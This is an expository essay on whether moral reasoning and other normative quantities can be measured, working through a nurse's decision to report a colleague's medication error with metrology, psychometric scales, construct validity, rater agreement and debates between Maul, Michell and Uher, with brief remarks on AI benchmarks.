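# Whether moral reasoning can be measured, and what counts as measuring a normative quantity

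## What does it mean to measure something in ethics?

Measurement in ethics is the attempt to assign numbers or grades to things such as actions, people's characters and the reasons people give for what they do. Psychologists score how children and professionals reason about dilemmas, hospitals survey nurses on whether they would report a mistake, and computer scientists grade AI systems' answers to ethical questions. Measuring and guessing are both kinds of evaluation, because both assign a value to a property, and philosophers have not settled what separates them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, there is little consensus on how to define measurement or on what sorts of things are measurable. In ethics, it is also often unclear which property a number describes.

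A small case shows the difficulty. A nurse finds that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient was not harmed, and the colleague has told nobody. The nurse must decide whether to report the error.

Reporting colleagues' errors helps a hospital to learn and makes errors rarer, as *Nurses' experiences of reporting the medical errors of their colleagues* points out, but the colleague may suffer for it. When Chegini, Kakemam and colleagues (2020) surveyed 256 emergency nurses in Tabriz, Iran, for *The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour*, only 19.7% of the answers to questions about whether their hospitals respond to errors without punishment were favourable. Nurses also disagree about whether to report harmless errors. One nurse interviewed in *Exploration of Nurses' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers towards Medication Error Reporting*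 held that "it does not matter if the error is big, mild, or small", while another said, "I will not report unless something happens to the patient".

### Four things to measure in one case

Someone who wants to put a number on this case could be after any of the following:

- how wrong it would be for the nurse to stay silent
- what share of people say that she should report
- how well she reasons about what to do
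- how honest a person she is

A measurand is the property that a measurement aims to find out about. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology produces the field's official vocabulary, in which *2.3 measurand* defines the term as "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" matters because measuring something can change it. A voltmeter can lower the voltage of the battery it tests, so the reading differs from the voltage the engineer wanted to know. Similarly, a nurse who knows that someone is testing her honesty may answer more scrupulously than usual. The engineer can calculate a correction from the known resistances, but nobody has a comparable formula for the nurse's answers.

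A person can do well on one of the four and badly on another. She might report only because she dislikes the colleague, and so reach the popular verdict by poor reasoning. A thoroughly honest person might reason badly about how much the colleague's interests count.

Even a slight change in a survey question changes what it measures. Sari, Baysal and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Decision Making Levels of Nursing Students*, gave 240 students in Turkey the Nursing Dilemma Test, a set of six scenarios that Patricia Crisham developed in 1981. On the scenario about a medication error, 74.2% answered that the nurse should report it now, 20.0% could not decide and 5.8% answered that she should not. Chegini and colleagues instead asked nurses what they *would* do. One of their three questions, whether the nurse would report a colleague's error that had no adverse effect on patients, is very close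 to the scenario above. Over the three questions together, 43% of the nurses showed a high intention to report. What nurses actually do is a third quantity. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, cites a study in which 89 of the 123 nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. These figures measure different things and come from different countries and questionnaires, so the differences between them don't show how far nurses fall short of their own standards.

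### What people think and what is right

A descriptive claim concerns what people think, say or do, while a normative claim concerns what is good, right or well reasoned. A careful survey can establish the share of people who say that the nurse should report, but the 74.2% figure does not establish the normative claim that silence would be wrong. If a hospital ran a campaign for openness and the figure rose to 95%, more people would believe that the nurse should report, but it would not follow that silence had become more wrong. Someone who thinks that "wrong" simply means "disapproved of by most of one's society" can draw the moral conclusion from the survey, but only by relying on a moral theory that the survey does not support.

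A normative quantity is a property that comes in amounts and concerns how good, right, wrong or well reasoned something is. The wrongness of silence would be one, if wrongness comes in amounts. The quality of the nurse's reasoning would be another. In the Nursing Dilemma Test, students rank six considerations for each scenario by importance. Their rankings yield a score for "principled thinking", the weight they give to moral principles, and a separate score for "practical consideration", the weight they give to factors such as staffing, hospital policy and the doctor's control. The rankings describe which considerations students put first, but someone has to make the normative claim that students who rank principles higher reason better before the score can count as a grade.

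Honesty has both descriptive and normative aspects. How often a nurse tells the truth when lying would be advantageous is a descriptive matter, but honesty as a virtue also involves judgement about what to disclose, to whom and why. An essay in The Hedgehog Review describes a conference at Oriel College, Oxford, on measuring virtue, with nearly 40 papers. Many speakers were confident that science can measure virtue or character, but virtually no two favoured the same method.

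### Constructs and the procedures that stand for them

Nobody can directly observe how well the nurse reasons. Psychologists call such a property a construct and infer it from what people do. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Honesty of character is a construct. Wrongness fits the definition badly because it belongs to the act of staying silent rather than to a person, and it may not show in anybody's behaviour.

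To score a construct, a researcher must choose a procedure to stand for it, a choice called operationalisation. The Nursing Dilemma Test operationalises moral reasoning as the ranking of ready-made statements. Another researcher might ask nurses to each write a page of reasons and have two ethicists grade the pages. The two procedures could easily put the same ten nurses in different orders.

One response is that the procedures don't measure any independent quantity that people could disagree about. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", so length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are strictly two concepts. On that view, the ranking test and the graded page would measure two different concepts of reasoning. Most philosophers rejected this position, partly because it makes every procedure automatically right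 about whatever it defines. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a researcher may record an animal's hunger as the hours since its last meal, but if hunger means the body's need for food, this measure omits how much energy the animal has used. One speaker at the Oxford conference similarly worried that character tests reduce virtue to "what virtue tests test".

A procedure can go wrong in two ways. It may lack reliability, which is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same score. If one ethicist marks the nurse's page "good" and the other marks it "weak", the grade depends more on the ethicist than on the nurse. Chegini and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76 for their three questions on reporting, where alpha expresses how closely the answers to several questions go together and has a maximum of 1. But a procedure can also give consistent scores while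 measuring the wrong thing. A nurse who wants to look conscientious will answer "always" all three times, and her answers will agree perfectly but mostly reflect that wish.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the construct its users claim to measure. Cronbach and Meehl explained how to check for it with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, and further findings can show which. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, then anxiety, not ambition, explains the pattern.

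The same method runs into trouble with moral reasoning, as the Turkish study shows. Second-year students averaged 51.09 for principled thinking, on a scale from 18 to 66, and fourth-year students averaged 46.28. At face value, the students nearer to qualifying reasoned worse. Sari and colleagues suggest that the younger students had ethics fresher in mind, because the school teaches it in the first two years. If so, the score partly reflects memory of a course. Another possibility is that time on the wards had taught the older students, who gave more weight to practical considerations, that staffing and policy bear on what a nurse ought to do. More data could test the memory explanation, but no correlation can decide whether the older students' priorities were a decline or an improvement. That depends on what good moral reasoning is, and a theory of good reasoning has to start by saying so,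 whereas a theory of anxiety can predict whose palms will sweat without judging which responses are good.

### Scales, and the trouble with averages

Even after someone has chosen a measurand and a procedure, how much one can learn from the resulting numbers depends on the scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguished four types of scale by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

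| Scale | Information in the numbers | Harmless changes | Familiar example | Example from the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any exchange of labels | Numbers on football shirts | 1 if her main reason is the patient, 2 if it is hospital rules |
| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | "Weak", "fair" or "good" reasoning |
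| Interval | Order and size of gaps | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | The date on which she reports |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and proportions | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | The hours she waits before reporting |

A six-hour wait is twice as long as a three-hour wait, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The interval and ratio examples in the last column are all descriptive facts about dates and hours. Grades of reasoning give only an order unless someone can show that the steps between them are equal. Whether wrongness or value has more structure than an order is a separate and hard question.

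If grades only rank pieces of moral reasoning, the numbers chosen to represent them can change who has the higher average. Suppose two nurses, X and Y, each write two pieces of moral reasoning, and a grader marks each piece "weak", "fair" or "good". X gets one "weak" and one "good", and Y gets "fair" twice. If the grader records the three grades as 1, 2 and 10, X averages 5.5 and Y averages 2. If the grader instead records them as 1, 9 and 10, which keeps them in the same order, X still averages 5.5 but Y averages 9.

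Let *w*, *f* and *g* be the numbers given to "weak", "fair" and "good". X has the higher average exactly when (*w* + *g*)/2 > *f*, or equivalently when *g* − *f* > *f* − *w*. This means the step from "fair" to "good" must be larger than the step from "weak" to "fair", but an ordinal scale doesn't specify the size of the steps. The usual labels 1, 2 and 3 don't avoid the problem, because they produce a tie only by assuming that the steps are equal.

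Some comparisons come out the same whichever numbers label the grades, as long as the numbers keep the grades in order. If Y had received "fair" and "good" against X's "weak" and "good", Y would have the higher average under every such labelling. The median, the middle grade in a ranked list, doesn't depend on the numbers either. Suppose X receives "weak", "good" and "good", and Y receives "fair" three times. X's median is always "good" and Y's is always "fair", but which of them has the higher average still depends on which of the two labellings is used. However, the median ignores X's one weak answer, which a hospital may be least willing to overlook.

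Stevens conceded that most scales in psychology are ordinal and that averaging them is often fruitful, though it produces errors wherever the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, went further and argued that scale types should not dictate the choice of statistics at all. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling unusually low shirt numbers to first-year football players. Shirt numbers are only labels, yet averaging them is a sensible way to test the accusation, because the accusation is about the numbers. Their point is sound, but it does not resolve the case of X and Y, where the question is who reasons better and the answer depends on a spacing that the grader made up. Anyone who averages moral grades should either defend the spacing or show that other spacings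 give the same result. Chegini and colleagues, for instance, report a mean of 3.4 for answers that run from "never" to "always", which treats the step from "never" to "rarely" as equal to the step from "usually" to "always".

### From Bentham to AI benchmarks

The wish to measure morals is much older than these tools. Aristotle classed justice as a quality, which admits of more and less, rather than a quantity, which can be equal or unequal. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) instead proposed judging an act by adding up the pleasures and pains for each person and then striking a balance over everyone. It listed seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, tendency to bring more of the same, freedom from the opposite, and the number of people it affects. In the nurse's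 case, the colleague's distress would go on one side and the risk to future patients on the other. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the full procedure before every moral judgement, only to keep it in view. He also noted that people who value a piece of land consider how long and how surely they will hold it, but never the intensity of the pleasures it may bring, since that depends on what each owner does with it.

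Twentieth-century psychologists set out to measure people rather than acts. Lawrence Kohlberg asked people about moral dilemmas and classified their reasons by stage of development. The Nursing Dilemma Test, which uses similar levels, is still in use. In a recent trial, *The effect and comparison of training in ethical decision-making*, 76.3% of 245 nurses scored at the middle, "conventional" level. Researchers now put such questions to language models, the AI systems that produce text, and they face the same problems psychologists did. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) notes that researchers test these models for reasoning and even for morality, and asks which account of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, they should adopt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that a model may closely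 match human answers by reproducing learned associations, without the psychological processes the test was designed to detect. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, from conference articles published between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often including those for alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

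## What makes an assigned number a measurement?

Suppose three people each give a nurse's moral reasoning 7 out of 10. The first compared her written reasons with sample pages, the second added up her answers to a questionnaire, and the third has never met her and guessed. The number alone doesn't show which of them, if any, measured something.

Maul, Mari and colleagues (2018), in *The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features*, distinguish measurements from other assigned numbers by the process that produces them. A process has a function, which is the relation between its inputs and outputs, and a structure, which is how it gets from one to the other. A thermometer that works by thermal expansion and one that works by electrical resistance have the same function but different structures. A guesser with a long run of luck would also have that function, but nobody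 could examine the guesses to find out how far to trust the next one.

On this account, a measurement doesn't have to be accurate. A kitchen scale that can be out by 50 grams still measures flour, because the cook can find the error by weighing objects of known weight. The authors argue that measurement earns public trust "because we know how much we can rely on it". They reject the simpler idea that a measurement is any evaluation that yields dependable knowledge, since nearly every form of inquiry would then count.

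In his foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences* (Mari, Wilson and Maul, 2023), Roman Morawski retells an old student joke that makes a similar point. An examiner asks how to measure the height of a building with a barometer, and the student proposes giving the barometer to the administrator in exchange for the building's plans. The plans may well give a more accurate height than air pressure would, but the student has not interacted with the building and does not know how the figure in the plans was obtained.

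### Objectivity, intersubjectivity and three kinds of uncertainty

Mari, Carbone and Petri proposed in 2012 that the quality of a measurement depends on its objectivity and intersubjectivity, and the 2018 paper builds on their proposal. Objectivity is the extent to which a result is about the measurand and nothing else. Intersubjectivity is the extent to which people in different places and times can interpret the result in the same way. Both words have a long history in philosophy, and Maul and colleagues warn that they use them in a narrower sense taken from metrology. An objective score for the nurse's reasoning, in this sense, would reflect her reasoning and not her handwriting. This sense of objectivity does not concern whether moral truths hold independently of anyone's opinion.

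Three kinds of uncertainty put figures on these two features. All three arise when the nurse steps on a bathroom scale.

Two kinds of uncertainty limit the objectivity of measurement. Definitional uncertainty comes from vagueness about the measurand, the quantity being measured. If a person's weight changes by a kilogram between morning and evening, then "her weight", without a time of day, has no value to the nearest gram, however good the scale. Instrumental uncertainty arises because instruments also respond to properties other than the measurand, which metrologists call influence properties. For example, a scale may give a different reading on a carpet or in a cold room.

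Calibration uncertainty limits intersubjectivity, the extent to which a measurement means the same thing to different people. A scale's manufacturer adjusts it using reference weights, which have been compared with more accurate weights, in a chain that ends at the definition of the kilogram. Each comparison adds a little uncertainty. But the chain, which metrologists call traceability, lets a doctor in Lima know what "62 kg" means on a scale in Tabriz.

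All three problems are worse for the score of 7 out of 10. "How well she reasons" could refer to this one case or to her work in general, and to her first thoughts or her considered view. Her fluency or tiredness may affect the score. No chain of comparisons connects a 7 at one hospital with a 7 at another.

More raters and longer tests can't repair a vague definition. When the components are independent, metrologists usually combine them by adding squares, so that the total uncertainty is *u* = √(*d*² + *i*² + *c*²), where *d*, *i* and *c* are the definitional, instrumental and calibration parts. Suppose that on the ten-point scale these are 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The total is √4.5, or about 2.12. If the hospital halves the instrumental part by hiring more raters, the total falls only to about 2.08. Halving the definitional part would bring it down to about 1.22. (The calculation assumes that the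 steps of the scale are equal.)

Psychologists have long worried about objectivity under other names. For instance, they say a test has "construct-irrelevant variance" when its scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Maul and colleagues find that intersubjectivity has received much less explicit attention, plausibly because the social sciences have no equivalent of the kilogram and its chain of reference weights. According to the abstract of *Intersubjectivity of measurement across the sciences*, researchers could also secure intersubjectivity for psychological and social properties by tracing results back to shared reference properties, but they do this less often in those fields.

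Venner (2020), in *Notes on Quality of Measurement Results*, reading notes on the 2018 paper, objects that reducing intersubjectivity to uncertainty "merely moves the evaluation problem to a higher level". Someone has to estimate the uncertainty, and others may doubt that estimate as much as they doubted the score. In physics, the regress stops in practice because national laboratories compare their standards and publish the differences. This is a social achievement as well as a technical one, and Venner complains that the paper introduces no such institution before it turns to social properties. The objection does not refute the account, but it shows that a hospital can't make its ethics scores intersubjective just by reporting an uncertainty of ±2.

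### Measuring what exists only in a mind

A common objection is that reasoning is subjective, so nobody can measure it objectively. *Just What is Social Ontology?* quotes a passage in which the philosopher John Searle separates two senses of "subjective" and "objective". The ontological sense concerns how a thing exists. A headache is ontologically subjective because it exists only as somebody's experience, whereas a mountain would exist even if nobody had ever seen it. The epistemic sense concerns claims and how people can know them. The claim that a nurse has had a headache since noon is epistemically objective if its truth doesn't depend on the attitudes of whoever is judging it. Searle applied the distinction to society. Money exists only because people treat it as money, yet anyone with access to the records can check how much is in an account.

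Maul and colleagues conclude that we can obtain epistemically objective information about something ontologically subjective without contradiction, a point they credit to an earlier paper by Maul. Realists about measurement agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a measurable property objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on the beliefs or methods of the people measuring it, which allows mental properties to count as objective.

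This answers the objection for some claims about the nurse. A careful interviewer might establish whether the risk to future patients crossed her mind, since that is a fact about her. The claim that she gave that risk enough weight is normative, and Searle's distinction doesn't settle whether anyone can know it impartially. A hospital could avoid this difficulty by checking her reasons against its written code of ethics, and two strangers could then reach the same result. But they would have measured only how well her reasons conform to the code, and she could conform perfectly to a bad code.

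### Three ways to compare a thing with a standard

To measure something is to compare it with a reference. Maul and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this and try them on weight, then on political orientation, defined as how far a person's beliefs fit a conservative rather than a progressive ideology. The same methods can be tried on the quality of the nurse's reasoning.

In the direct synchronous method, the instrument compares the object with a standard while both are present. For example, a shopkeeper puts a bag of flour on one pan of a balance and tries standard weights on the other until the pans are level. The method needs little theory, only the assumptions that the flour and the standard weights are comparable in weight and that the balance responds only to weight.

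To measure political orientation against reference standards, researchers could pick three people as models of a progressive, a neutral and a conservative outlook and ask which of them a new person most resembles. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness also uses reference standards, but one mineral visibly scratches another, and no instrument compares two people's politics that way. The paper expresses doubt that the method could work for political orientation. It adds that knowledge of physical properties usually began with side-by-side comparisons, such as which stick is longer or which stone is warmer, while research on psychological properties tends to skip that stage and go straight to numbers. It suggests that this might be one reason why the empirical basis of psychological research is sometimes weaker.

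A hospital could try the method with three sample pages of moral reasoning, which its ethics committee has labelled weak, fair and good. The sample pages would be the reference standards, and a grader who compared the nurse's page with each of them would serve as the balance. But a grader also responds to style, length and whether the nurse reaches the verdict the grader prefers. The grader also sees only the page, and a nurse who thinks well but writes badly will produce a poor one. The comparison is therefore direct only if the quantity being measured is the quality of the page.

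The direct asynchronous method replaces the side-by-side comparison with an instrument calibrated beforehand. If a spring stretches 2 cm under 1 kg and 4 cm under 2 kg, and stretches evenly in between, then an object that stretches it 3 cm weighs 1.5 kg. The brass weights are still the reference standards, but they don't have to be present when the object is weighed. The method needs more theory than a balance does, because its users have to believe that the weight causes the stretch and know how the two are related.

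A questionnaire on political orientation works the same way. The person's outlook causes her to endorse some statements and reject others, and the researcher condenses her answers into a score. To calibrate the questionnaire as an engineer calibrates a spring, the researcher would give it to people whose political orientation is already known. Social scientists usually give this step no explicit attention, according to Maul and colleagues. They repeatedly refine the questions and the definition of political orientation together, whereas someone who calibrates a scale can take the definition of weight as given.

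One way to discipline this process is a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Let *p* be the probability that a person endorses a given conservative statement, *θ* the person's degree of conservatism and *b* how extreme the statement is. The model is then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*.

If two people with values *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ respond to the same statement, the difference between their log-odds is (*θ*₁ − *b*) − (*θ*₂ − *b*) = *θ*₁ − *θ*₂. The statement's value, *b*, drops out, so any other statement that fits the model would give the same comparison. Rasch called this "specific objectivity", and Maul and colleagues liken it to the requirement that a bag of flour have the same mass on every good balance. Real answers may fail this demanding condition. Even when they meet it, the fit between answers and model doesn't determine what the questionnaire measures,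 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

A student's score for principled thinking on the Nursing Dilemma Test is what metrologists call an indication, which describes the state of the instrument after use, like the stretch of the spring in a spring scale. A claim about how well the student reasons is a measurement outcome, and inferring it from the score requires calibrating the test. The reference standards would have to be nurses whose quality of reasoning is already known from another source. Professors of ethics could be used instead, but someone would have to show that they reason better about hospital wards than nurses do, and using the test to show this would be circular.

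In the indirect method, researchers measure other properties and calculate the one they want. If a block has a volume of 0.002 cubic metres and a density of 500 kilograms per cubic metre, they can calculate that its mass is 1 kg without weighing it. The measurements rely on reference standards for volume and density. For political orientation, researchers might measure attitudes to taxation, abortion and the privatisation of education, each with its own set of questions, and combine the results.

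Senghor and Racine (2022), in *How to evaluate the quality of an ethical deliberation*, divide deliberation into three moments: broadening and deepening one's understanding of the situation, envisioning what one might do, and reaching a judgement by comparing the options. A hospital could score a nurse on each moment against its own sample pages and then combine the scores. Suppose one nurse scores 8, 6 and 2 and a colleague scores 5, 5 and 5. If the moments count equally, the first nurse is ahead, averaging 5.3 to her colleague's 5. If the final judgement counts double, she is behind, with 4.5 to 5. Physics explains why volume and density have to be multiplied to give mass, but no comparable law of deliberation fixes the weights. Senghor and Racine write that the indicators of high-quality ethical deliberation "remain vague and unclear".

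It also matters whether the combined score represents something beyond its parts. Socio-economic status is often just a name for a mixture of income, wealth, education and place of residence, so computing it summarises those facts without revealing a new one. Maul and colleagues count such totals as summaries and reserve "measurement" for inferences to a property that the researcher didn't already know. If "good moral reasoning" is only shorthand for a weighted total of three grades, the total summarises the grades. If it names a capacity that also shows in cases the hospital never tested, the total might measure that capacity, but the hospital needs evidence that the capacity exists and affects the grades. Test designers often define their terms too loosely for anyone to tell whether they are trying to summarise or measure, or which of the three methods they are using.

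### Two raters who agree

Researchers who grade moral reasoning usually defend their grades by showing that different raters agree. Suppose two raters read the same 100 essays on the nurse's dilemma, and each passes 50. If they give the same result on 90 essays, then both pass 45, both fail 45, and each passes 5 that the other fails.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 45 | 5 |
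| Rater A fails | 5 | 45 |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the raters each passed half of the essays at random, they would both pass about a quarter and both fail about a quarter, and so agree on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the greatest possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers would consider good.

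But both raters may be responding to length. Suppose that half of the 100 essays are well reasoned, that length is unrelated to quality, and that rater A passes the 50 longest. Then 25 of the essays A passes are well reasoned, and 25 of those A fails are badly reasoned. A is right about 50 essays, no better than chance, so the kappa between A's results and the essays' true quality is 0. Rater B differs from A on only ten essays, so B can be right about 60 at most, for a kappa of 0.2. The raters therefore agree closely with each other even though their results have little or no relation to the quality they claim to grade.

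Length would be an influence property here. A researcher could test for it by writing out the same reasons in 200 words and in 600 words and seeing whether the longer version passes more often. Even if it doesn't, the raters could still be influenced by vocabulary or by whether they agree with the verdict. Each possible influence needs its own check, and agreement among the raters can't replace any of these checks.

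Agreement is also not enough for intersubjectivity. Two raters who trained together in one hospital may apply the same cut-off, but a reader elsewhere who sees "pass" can't tell where that cut-off lies without the sample pages or some other reference that both sides can inspect. Poor agreement is still informative, because if the two raters had matched on only 55 essays, at least one of them would have been judging the quality of the reasoning poorly.

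### Rival definitions

Under some rival definitions, whether a process counts as measurement depends only on its output. The physicist Herbert Dingle defined measurement in 1950 as "any precisely specified operation that yields a number". Stevens, who drew up the four types of scale, was about as liberal, and counted any consistent and non-random assignment as measurement in the broad sense. On such a definition, counting the letter *e* in the nurse's essay is a measurement, and it does measure the number of *e*'s. The definition goes wrong by letting the researcher call the result "moral reasoning" without further justification.

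Operationalists, who identify a concept with the procedure for applying it, can say that no further reason is necessary. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence this way, as what intelligence tests measure. This removes definitional uncertainty, because the test is the definition. Carl Hempel objected that operationalists can't define dispositions such as solubility in water, and his objection applies with some force to ethics. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. The nurse's moral competence likewise covers dilemmas that she will never face, so no finite set of operations can capture all of it. A milder version of operationalism holds that a test gives a construct a provisional meaning that later findings may correct. This version is compatible with most of what Maul and colleagues say, but it drops the claim that the test can't be wrong.

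Whether the experiment in *Measurement of Ethical Values* counts as measurement depends on the definition used. Three groups of college students recorded over several days how good or bad their successive situations were. Some judgements used named categories, and others used numbers that the students chose within limits. Both kinds of judgement had the same mathematical relation, a power law, to the situations' average duration. Stevens could have accepted this as measurement because the students' numbers followed a stable pattern. Maul and colleagues would have to ask whether the pattern reflects how good the situations were or how students use words and numbers for good and bad. The students had no reference situation of known goodness against which anyone could check this.

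Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, defines measurement much more strictly. He holds that measurement in science means only the assessment of quantity, and that measuring is estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. On this view, no instrument can measure a property that isn't a quantity. He complains that psychologists assume their constructs are quantities and never seriously test the assumption. If Michell is right, grades such as "weak", "fair" and "good" are not measurements unless somebody shows that they reflect an underlying quantity. Maul and colleagues reply that his rule would exclude many accepted measurements in the physical sciences, and potentially all of those in the social sciences. Their own account allows in principle for measuring properties that are ordered but not quantitative, though they don't develop that case.

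This part of the disagreement is largely about the word "measurement". A hospital that ranks pages reliably has learned the same thing whether or not Michell would call the ranking a measurement. His demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, because people who call a ranking a measurement tend to go on to compute averages and ratios, which require more than an order.

The representational theory of measurement, which Patrick Suppes and others developed from the 1950s, defines measurement as a mapping that preserves structure. If the relation "better reasoned than" among essays is orderly enough, numbers can represent it. The theory specifies which patterns of comparison justify which scale, but it doesn't cover how people make the comparisons. This omission matters for the raters who respond to length, because "longer than" is also a consistent ordering. Their ranking therefore satisfies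 the conditions for an ordinal scale as well as a ranking by quality would. Maul and colleagues object more generally that a formal relation between inputs and outputs can't distinguish dependable processes from undependable ones that behave alike.

These theories can be compatible, since some concern the mathematics of scales and others the meaning of terms or the work of instruments. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes combining representational theory with metrology and psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing, because AI evaluation currently resembles a "wild-west" of incomparable results. Perrier also mentions that reliability is difficult to check for AI systems. Researchers check it by repeating a measurement on something that hasn't changed, but AI systems change with further training, sometimes in ways nobody can directly observe.

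### The dispute over rating scales

Much of the evidence about moral reasoning comes from rating scales, on which people tick boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Jana Uher, a psychologist at the University of Greenwich, argues that such scales don't measure anything in the people who fill them in. *Statistics is not measurement* (Uher, 2025), an article in Frontiers in Psychology, sets two criteria for measurement. A researcher must be justified in attributing the result to the measurand and to nothing else, and the public must be able to interpret what the quantity means. These criteria are very close to objectivity and intersubjectivity, but Uher's conclusion about psychology is much less favorable.

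Uher uses a bag of apples to explain the difference between measuring something and only assigning it a number. The shopkeeper measures the apples' weight on a scale, but people assign their price for practical reasons, and it changes with supply and demand while the apples stay the same. Uher thinks that psychological scores resemble prices. They have no unit, so a score of 51 has meaning only in comparison with other people's scores. The scores may still help predict who will do well in a job, and she grants that psychometrics serves such purposes well.

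Uher's most concrete argument is about how researchers turn answers into numbers. They commonly record "strongly disagree" as 1, "disagree" as 2, "neither" as 3 and "agree" as 4. Uher asks why "agree" should reflect more of anything than "disagree" does. Someone who ticks "neither" may have no opinion or may find the statement irrelevant, and it is odd to say that this person has more of something than someone who strongly disagrees. Uher thinks raters treat the answers as different in kind.

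A defender can partly answer this by saying that the numbers may stand for positions on a line from rejection to endorsement, with "neither" as a sensible midpoint for people who are torn. But a nurse who ticks "neither" because the statement doesn't apply to her ward has no position on that line, and she still gets a 3, the same as a nurse who is torn. A researcher could find such cases by asking nurses what they meant, the kind of work that Uher says psychologists neglect.

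Other contributors to the same debate suspect that questionnaires mostly pick up relations between words. The collection that Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl (2025) introduce in *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* includes "Measuring the menu, not the food", by Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh defended psychometrics against Michell in 2004, arguing that researchers do test whether a construct is a quantity. Researchers start from the hypothesis that it is one, build a statistical model such as Rasch's on that hypothesis, and check whether people's answers fit. A good fit, they argue, confirms the hypothesis indirectly. Uher answers that such a model relates data to other data. It can show that the answers are consistent with one another, but not how they came about or what in the person they represent. This seems right as a criticism of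 statistical fit on its own, since the two raters' results would also be consistent. But it doesn't rule out establishing what the answers represent by other means, such as experiments that change the supposed cause and track the scores.

On Borsboom's definition, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This requirement is reasonable for anxiety but awkward for the quality of moral reasoning. When a nurse takes a test of moral reasoning, her thoughts cause her to tick certain boxes, and someone else then judges those thoughts to be good or bad. It is not obvious that the goodness of her thoughts itself has any effect on which boxes she ticks.

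Maul and colleagues defend psychological measurement in a different way. They concede that the social sciences mostly lack reference standards and clear definitions, but regard this as a stage in their development, not an essential difference from physics. The history of temperature measurement gives some support for this view. Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that different thermometer fluids expand at different rates, and held that there was no fact about which of them expands evenly until people chose one as the standard. Physicists, too, once had to settle what they were measuring while they built the instruments. Uher replies that physicists had an advantage because voltage, current and resistance always stand in the same relation, so they could use one to check another, whereas people's thoughts and the meanings of their words shift with context. She thinks it is a mistake to widen the definition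 of measurement for psychology's benefit.

On moral reasoning, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would tell the hospital that its 7 out of 10 currently has no traceable reference and only a vague measurand. They would differ over whether the number is, at best, a poor measurement, as Maul and colleagues would say, or a useful quantification, as Uher would. Uher recommends that psychologists study what people say in their own words, with the help of AI language models, and warns against using those models to write more standard questionnaires. By that advice, the nurse's page of reasons is better than a list of boxes, but the hospital would still need sample pages or some other standard, because whoever reads the page has to decide how good it is.

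Many test designers don't enter this debate. Maul, Torres Irribarra and Wilson (2016), in *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement*, report that most of their colleagues don't know the literature and that those who do tend to dismiss it. Some accept a strict definition and treat psychological "measurement" as a metaphor. Others say that psychologists and physicists may use the same word for unrelated activities. Either position is consistent, but neither justifies giving a test score the authority of a reading from a bathroom scale. Robert Mislevy, who works on educational testing, writes in another foreword to the book by Mari and colleagues that people usually go wrong by justifying their numbers with a weak definition of measurement and then interpreting and using them according to a strong one. A hospital makes this mistake if it calls a questionnaire score a measurement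 because it followed a rule in adding up the answers, and then refuses a nurse promotion on the grounds that her moral reasoning is 12% below average.

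## Can rightness, wrongness or value be a quantity?

Claims that one nurse reasons 12% worse than another, or that one lie is twice as wrong as another, assume that the quality of reasoning and wrongness come in amounts. The representational theory of measurement offers a way to test this assumption with representation theorems, which are proofs that suitable numbers exist whenever comparisons between things meet certain conditions.

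### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose an ethics committee ranks three responses the nurse could make to her colleague's error: staying silent, talking to the colleague privately, or reporting it. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a simple recipe for turning such a ranking into numbers. The first option can have any positive number, so let silence be 1. The committee ranks reporting higher, so reporting gets 1 + ½ = 1.5. Talking privately ranks between the two, so it gets their average, 1.25.

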